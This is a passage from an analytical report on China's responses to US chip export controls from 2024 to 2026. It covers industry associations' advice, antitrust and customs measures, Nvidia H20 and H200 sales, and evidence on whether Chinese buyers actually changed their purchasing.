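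Huawei's experience is weak evidence about an ordinary carmaker or phone company, because Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019 and could buy those chips only under a special licence. Qualcomm's revenue from Chinese customers rose by a third in the same year, which suggests that supply had not broken down. Its report also listed pressure from the Chinese government and possible Chinese restrictions among the reasons customers might leave. American export policy had made US chips riskier to buy, and much riskier for companies on the Entity List. But CSIA's statement covered all US chips and all buyers, and the evidence from 2024 doesn't support so broad a claim.

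### What would bear out each reading

New orders from Beijing, especially ones that covered private companies, would support the view of CSET and Liu's analyst. Further replacement of US chips in state telecom networks would be weaker evidence, because the government had reportedly decided on this before December 2024.

If Nunlist was right, sales should have depended on price and the supply of alternatives, and the advice should have had little visible effect. The first full-year figures fit this. Qualcomm's revenue from Chinese customers rose to $20.3 billion in the year to September 2025, again 46 percent of the total, according to *Segment Information*. Chinese customers still provided about 20 percent of Texas Instruments' revenue in 2025, according to the company's risk disclosures in Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard*. A fall in Nvidia's Chinese sales would be harder to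 interpret, because US controls could cause it just as easily as Chinese caution.

If the statements were a bargaining tactic, Beijing would tighten its measures when talks with Washington went badly and relax them when talks went well. CSIA's complaint that US chips are unreliable would look stronger if the United States cut off chips it had previously allowed American companies to sell.

The best test of Hu's reading would be a US chip that Washington allowed China to buy and that outperformed the Chinese alternatives. If Chinese companies chose not to buy it, they did have confidence in other suppliers. If they tried to buy it and their own government stopped them, that would support CSET's view more than Hu's.

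## From advice to import limits, December 2024 to December 2026

The four associations had only advised companies to be careful. Over the next two years Chinese regulators took steps with more force behind them, most of them aimed at Nvidia, and the US government kept changing what Nvidia could sell. These were the main steps:

| Date | Who acted | Step | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 Dec 2024 | China's market regulator | Antitrust investigation of Nvidia | On Nvidia, not on buyers |
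| 11 Apr 2025 | CSIA | Notice on declaring a chip's country of origin | No, but it cited customs rules that were |
| 24 Apr 2025 | Chinese customs | Reported tariff waiver for most US-made chips | Yes, though unpublished |
| 31 Jul 2025 | China's internet regulator | Summons to Nvidia over the H20 | On Nvidia, not on buyers |
| 13 Sep 2025 | China's commerce ministry | Anti-dumping case on US analog chips | Not unless duties followed |
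| Mid-Sep 2025 | China's internet regulator | Reported instruction to cancel orders for one Nvidia chip | In practice, though unpublished |
| Jan 2026 | US government | Case-by-case licences for H200 sales | Yes |
| By Aug 2026 | Chinese authorities | Case-by-case approval of H200 imports | Yes |
| 17 Nov 2026 | Nvidia | Announcement that H200 shipments had stopped | Seller's decision |

### An antitrust case about supply

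The State Administration for Market Regulation, which enforces China's competition law, opened a case against Nvidia six days after the associations' statements. Digital Policy Alert's *State Administration for Market Regulation released preliminary findings* dates the start of the case to 9 December 2024. It concerned Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, which the regulator had approved in 2020 on condition that Nvidia kept supplying Chinese customers. US export controls later stopped Nvidia from selling those customers its best chips, and the regulator alleged that Nvidia had broken its commitment. WilmerHale pointed out that the two countries' laws placed conflicting demands on Nvidia.

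CSIA had also complained of unstable supply, but the regulator could penalize a seller for it. The case rested on the idea that Chinese companies were entitled to buy more from Nvidia, so it gave them no reason to buy less.

On 15 September 2025 the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated the anti-monopoly law and the 2020 decision. Xinhua's *China launches further probe into Nvidia's anti-trust violations* (2025) reported a further investigation but no penalty. US and Chinese officials were in Madrid that day for trade talks, and Bloomberg's *China Targets Nvidia Over 2020 Deal, Straining Trade Talks* (2025) described the finding as a way to raise pressure on Washington. That description fits Rhodium Group's view that Beijing was collecting measures to bargain with.

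### Which chips counted as American in April 2025

In April 2025 President Trump raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145 percent, and China raised its own on US goods to 125 percent. Chip importers then had to work out which chips counted as American, since a company may design a chip in California and have it made in Taiwan and packaged in Malaysia.

CSIA answered on 11 April in an "urgent notice" on its WeChat account, which said that a chip's country of origin is where its wafer was fabricated, meaning where the circuits were built on the silicon. CSIA had no power to set this rule. According to *Regarding the "Origin" Identification Rules* (2025), it cited customs regulations and recommended that importers fill in their declarations on that basis.

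The rule affected US chipmakers differently depending on where their chips were made. Baptista and Pan (2025), in *US chipmakers outsourcing manufacturing will escape China's tariffs*, cited an analysis by EETop, a Chinese chip-industry forum. TSMC makes Qualcomm's and AMD's chips in Taiwan, so customs would treat them as Taiwanese and charge no retaliatory tariff. Chips that Intel, Texas Instruments, Analog Devices and Onsemi make in their US factories could face the full rate. At 125 percent, an importer would pay $22.50 before other taxes for a $10 chip from a Texas factory, and $10 for the same chip from Taiwan.

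CAAM and CACE had written in December of lost trust in chips from US companies, but the customs rule depended only on the factory's location, so Qualcomm escaped despite its heavy reliance on Chinese customers. Share prices also matched each company's exposure much more closely than they had on 3 December. Texas Instruments fell more than 8 percent and Intel more than 6 percent, while AMD rose 6 percent and Nvidia 2.6 percent.

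The notice suited some of CSIA's own members. Texas Instruments' simpler chips compete with those from Chinese factories, and Chinese chipmakers' shares surged that day. Analysts at Bernstein, an investment research firm, said investors had generally expected a chip's origin to depend on where it was packaged, and packaging is much easier to move than a wafer factory. But CSIA was explaining an existing customs rule, so the outcome isn't good evidence that it set out to hurt Texas Instruments.

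Within two weeks the government had waived the tariff even on some chips made in the United States. Liu and Gan reported in *China quietly rolls back retaliatory tariffs on some US-made semiconductors* that three import agencies in Shenzhen had found eight kinds of integrated circuit exempt, covering most chips except memory. One agency learned of the exemption only when it filed a customs declaration. Beijing never announced the waiver, customs offices told CNN they were unaware of it, and the Chinese magazine Caijing took down its report after about three hours. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025) lists the exemption as running from 24 April to 13 May.

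The waiver is strong evidence that China still depended on US chips. Less than five months after CSIA called them unreliable, the government waived a tariff on them during a trade war, and it seems to have wanted to avoid publicity. Duncan Clark, chairman of the investment advisory firm BDA, told CNN that China did not yet have "autonomy in chips".

### Security questions and reported instructions not to buy

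The H20 was a weakened AI chip that Nvidia had designed for China to stay within US limits. US rules allowed it when CSIA wrote its statement, but in April 2025 Washington began requiring a licence for it, which cut off sales, and then relented in the summer. CSIA had warned about this kind of reversal.

On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator that had acted against Micron in 2023, summoned Nvidia and demanded an explanation of "backdoor safety risks" in the H20. According to Fortune (2025), the concern was that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) linked the matter to calls by some US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Those calls might give a Chinese buyer reason to worry about future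 chips, but they are not evidence that the H20 had such a function.

CSIA had used "no longer safe" in December 2024 to mean that supply was insecure, but now a regulator was asking whether the chip itself was dangerous. The summons did not forbid anyone to buy the H20, and few companies could have bought it then anyway. Trump had agreed in August to allow sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue, but in mid-September Nvidia said it had shipped no H20s to China under the deal and that Washington had not yet settled how to collect the money, according to The Standard's *Nvidia CEO Huang caught between US Chinas larger agendas*.

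In August, Bloomberg and the Financial Times had also reported that Chinese authorities were telling large technology companies to avoid or suspend purchases of the H20. Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025) reported, from unnamed sources, that in mid-September the internet regulator told Alibaba and others to stop testing another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and cancel their orders. Nvidia had designed the chip to avoid US restrictions. It was made for workstations, but companies could also use it for AI, and several had planned to buy tens of thousands.

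The instruction was narrower than early headlines suggested. The Financial Times first reported that it covered "all" Nvidia AI chips but then removed the word, according to a correction in Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025). The regulator published nothing, so the instruction's legal basis is unknown, although a company like Alibaba would hardly treat a direct instruction from its regulator as optional. The instruction may have cost Nvidia less than the planned orders imply. Reuters had reported that demand for the chip was lukewarm and that some large technology companies had declined to order it because they thought it was poor value.

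Texas Instruments and Analog Devices faced a separate threat on 13 September, when China's Ministry of Commerce opened an anti-dumping investigation into certain analog chips from the United States. Analog chips handle continuous signals such as voltage, sound and temperature, and cars contain many of them. Dumping means exporting goods below their normal value, and a finding of dumping can lead to extra duties. The ministry also opened an investigation into whether US chip measures discriminated against China, which the law firm Han Kun described as the first of its kind for chips. Buyers signing long contracts for US analog chips now had to consider the risk of a duty, although neither investigation immediately made US chips illegal or more expensive.

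### The H200 in 2026

The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation and is far more powerful than the H20. Washington had barred its export to China until Trump said, after a 2025 summit with Xi Jinping, that he would allow sales to approved customers. In January 2026 the US government began reviewing export applications one by one, subject to security conditions. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan. Under the arrangement, they pass through the United States and incur a 25 percent tariff there before going to China. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report.

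A US licence was not enough to get a chip into mainland China, because Beijing also limited imports. In July The Information, a technology publication, reported that Chinese officials had told companies they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training AI models. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. Officials wanted companies to prioritise Chinese processors for inference, or running a finished model.

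The first Nvidia H200 chips reached China in August. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that most of the licensed chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which did not have enough electricity to run them. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips.

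By early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, two people told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). Several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 in the preceding months, and small numbers had come in through intermediaries, but Beijing had still not approved large-scale imports. Asked about US chip sales on 9 November, a foreign ministry spokesman said China's position was "consistent" and referred questions about the details to the responsible authorities, China Central Television reported.

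On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October. She said it was no longer shipping them and had left them out of its forecast. She did not explain why, or say whether the halt was permanent. The stockpile may be the reason, since a seller gains little by adding to chips that its customers can't import, but this is a guess.

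The $2.4 billion can't be the price of the whole stockpile, because it would come to only $4,000 a chip. Reuters' figures for the unofficial market imply that an eight-chip H200 server cost about $300,000 in late 2025, or $38,000 a chip including the rest of the server. At that price $2.4 billion would buy around 63,000 chips, roughly the total if several companies had received 10,000 each. Nvidia may have sold the chips in Hong Kong in earlier quarters or not yet counted them as sales, or Reuters' sources may have overestimated their number.

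### The response to the US rules of 2026

Washington tightened other rules while it was licensing the H200. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department moved to stop companies from sending the most advanced chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell processors, to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to CCPIT's *Washington moves to block Chinese firms located outside China* (2026). On 16 November it issued a broader rule requiring licences to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, where it saw a high risk that the chips would end up in China. Data centres anywhere in the world will also need a US licence to rent out large amounts of computing power from advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, according to CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026).

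These rules gave CSIA a better case than it had in 2024. A Chinese company that had responded to earlier controls by renting Nvidia chips in Malaysia could now lose access to those too. But CSIA does not appear to have repeated its warning after either rule, and it is unclear whether the other three associations did.

The Chinese government responded instead. On 4 June a commerce ministry spokeswoman said that US abuse of export controls had seriously undermined the stability of chip supply chains (Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply* (2026)). This was close to CSIA's 2024 argument, but without the advice to buyers. On 17 November the ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026)). The foreign ministry called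 the new rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion* (2026)).

One reason for CSIA's apparent silence may be that Beijing no longer needed an association to ask for caution, because it could now decide how many H200s each company received. CSIA also maintained relations with the US industry. On 11 June, a week after the commerce ministry's first response, CSIA's delegation met SIA's in Geneva, where the World Semiconductor Council (2026) held its thirtieth meeting and issued a joint statement.

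### What made buyers change

In 2026, Chinese import limits were the main constraint on purchases of H200 AI chips. Washington had approved ten buyers, and if each was allowed 100,000 chips, US licences would have permitted up to a million. Beijing was reportedly prepared to admit fewer than 200,000. Chinese companies wanted more than they were getting. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier.

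This goes against Hu Xijin's view that Chinese companies were growing confident enough to do without American chips. According to James's headline, homemade chips were cornering the Chinese market. That may well be true, but a large market share shows little about quality when the government keeps out the main competitor. Reuters reported that the H200 still had capabilities that Chinese chips could not match, especially for training. Domestic chips were probably good enough for much inference work, since officials would otherwise have had trouble reserving it for them. Better Chinese chips made the import limits workable, but they don't explain why companies were paying triple for the American chip.

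US licensing mattered more for more powerful chips. Washington did not allow Nvidia's Blackwell AI processors to go to China, and servers containing them cost more than 20 million yuan each on the unofficial market. US policy also affected demand for other chips, because Chinese companies would have been much less interested in the older H200 if they had been able to buy Blackwell processors.

The available figures show little sign that the associations' advice had any effect of its own, even in the months before Chinese regulators intervened, when an effect would have been clearest. China imported $11.7 billion of chips from the United States in 2024, according to the customs data that Liu and Gan cited. Imports in the first ten months totaled $9.6 billion, so the monthly average was slightly higher in November and December. Those two months include only four weeks after the statements,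 and many of the chips that arrived in those weeks were already on order. But Qualcomm's share of revenue from Chinese customers also held steady through September 2025.

ISC had told internet companies to choose US chips carefully, but they kept ordering them whenever they could. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful product that US rules allowed. At list price the order was worth over $35 billion, more than six times Nvidia's Chinese revenue in the quarter before the associations' statements. Large customers rarely pay list price, and orders are not always delivered, as with the H200. Even so, placing the order showed that the companies had not heeded the warning.

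It is harder to judge whether buyers of chips for cars and servers followed the advice. Chinese customers' share of revenue at Texas Instruments, a major supplier to carmakers, did not fall in 2025, despite the tariffs and the anti-dumping case. But the company also sells to many other industries, so carmakers could have bought less without the overall share falling. Carmakers also choose the chips for a new model years before it goes on sale, so one that followed CAAM's advice in December 2024 could still have been buying American chips for its existing models two years later. The procurement standards of December 2023 were already steering Party and government offices away from Intel and AMD server processors, so a later fall in those sales would not be evidence that buyers had followed the associations' advice.
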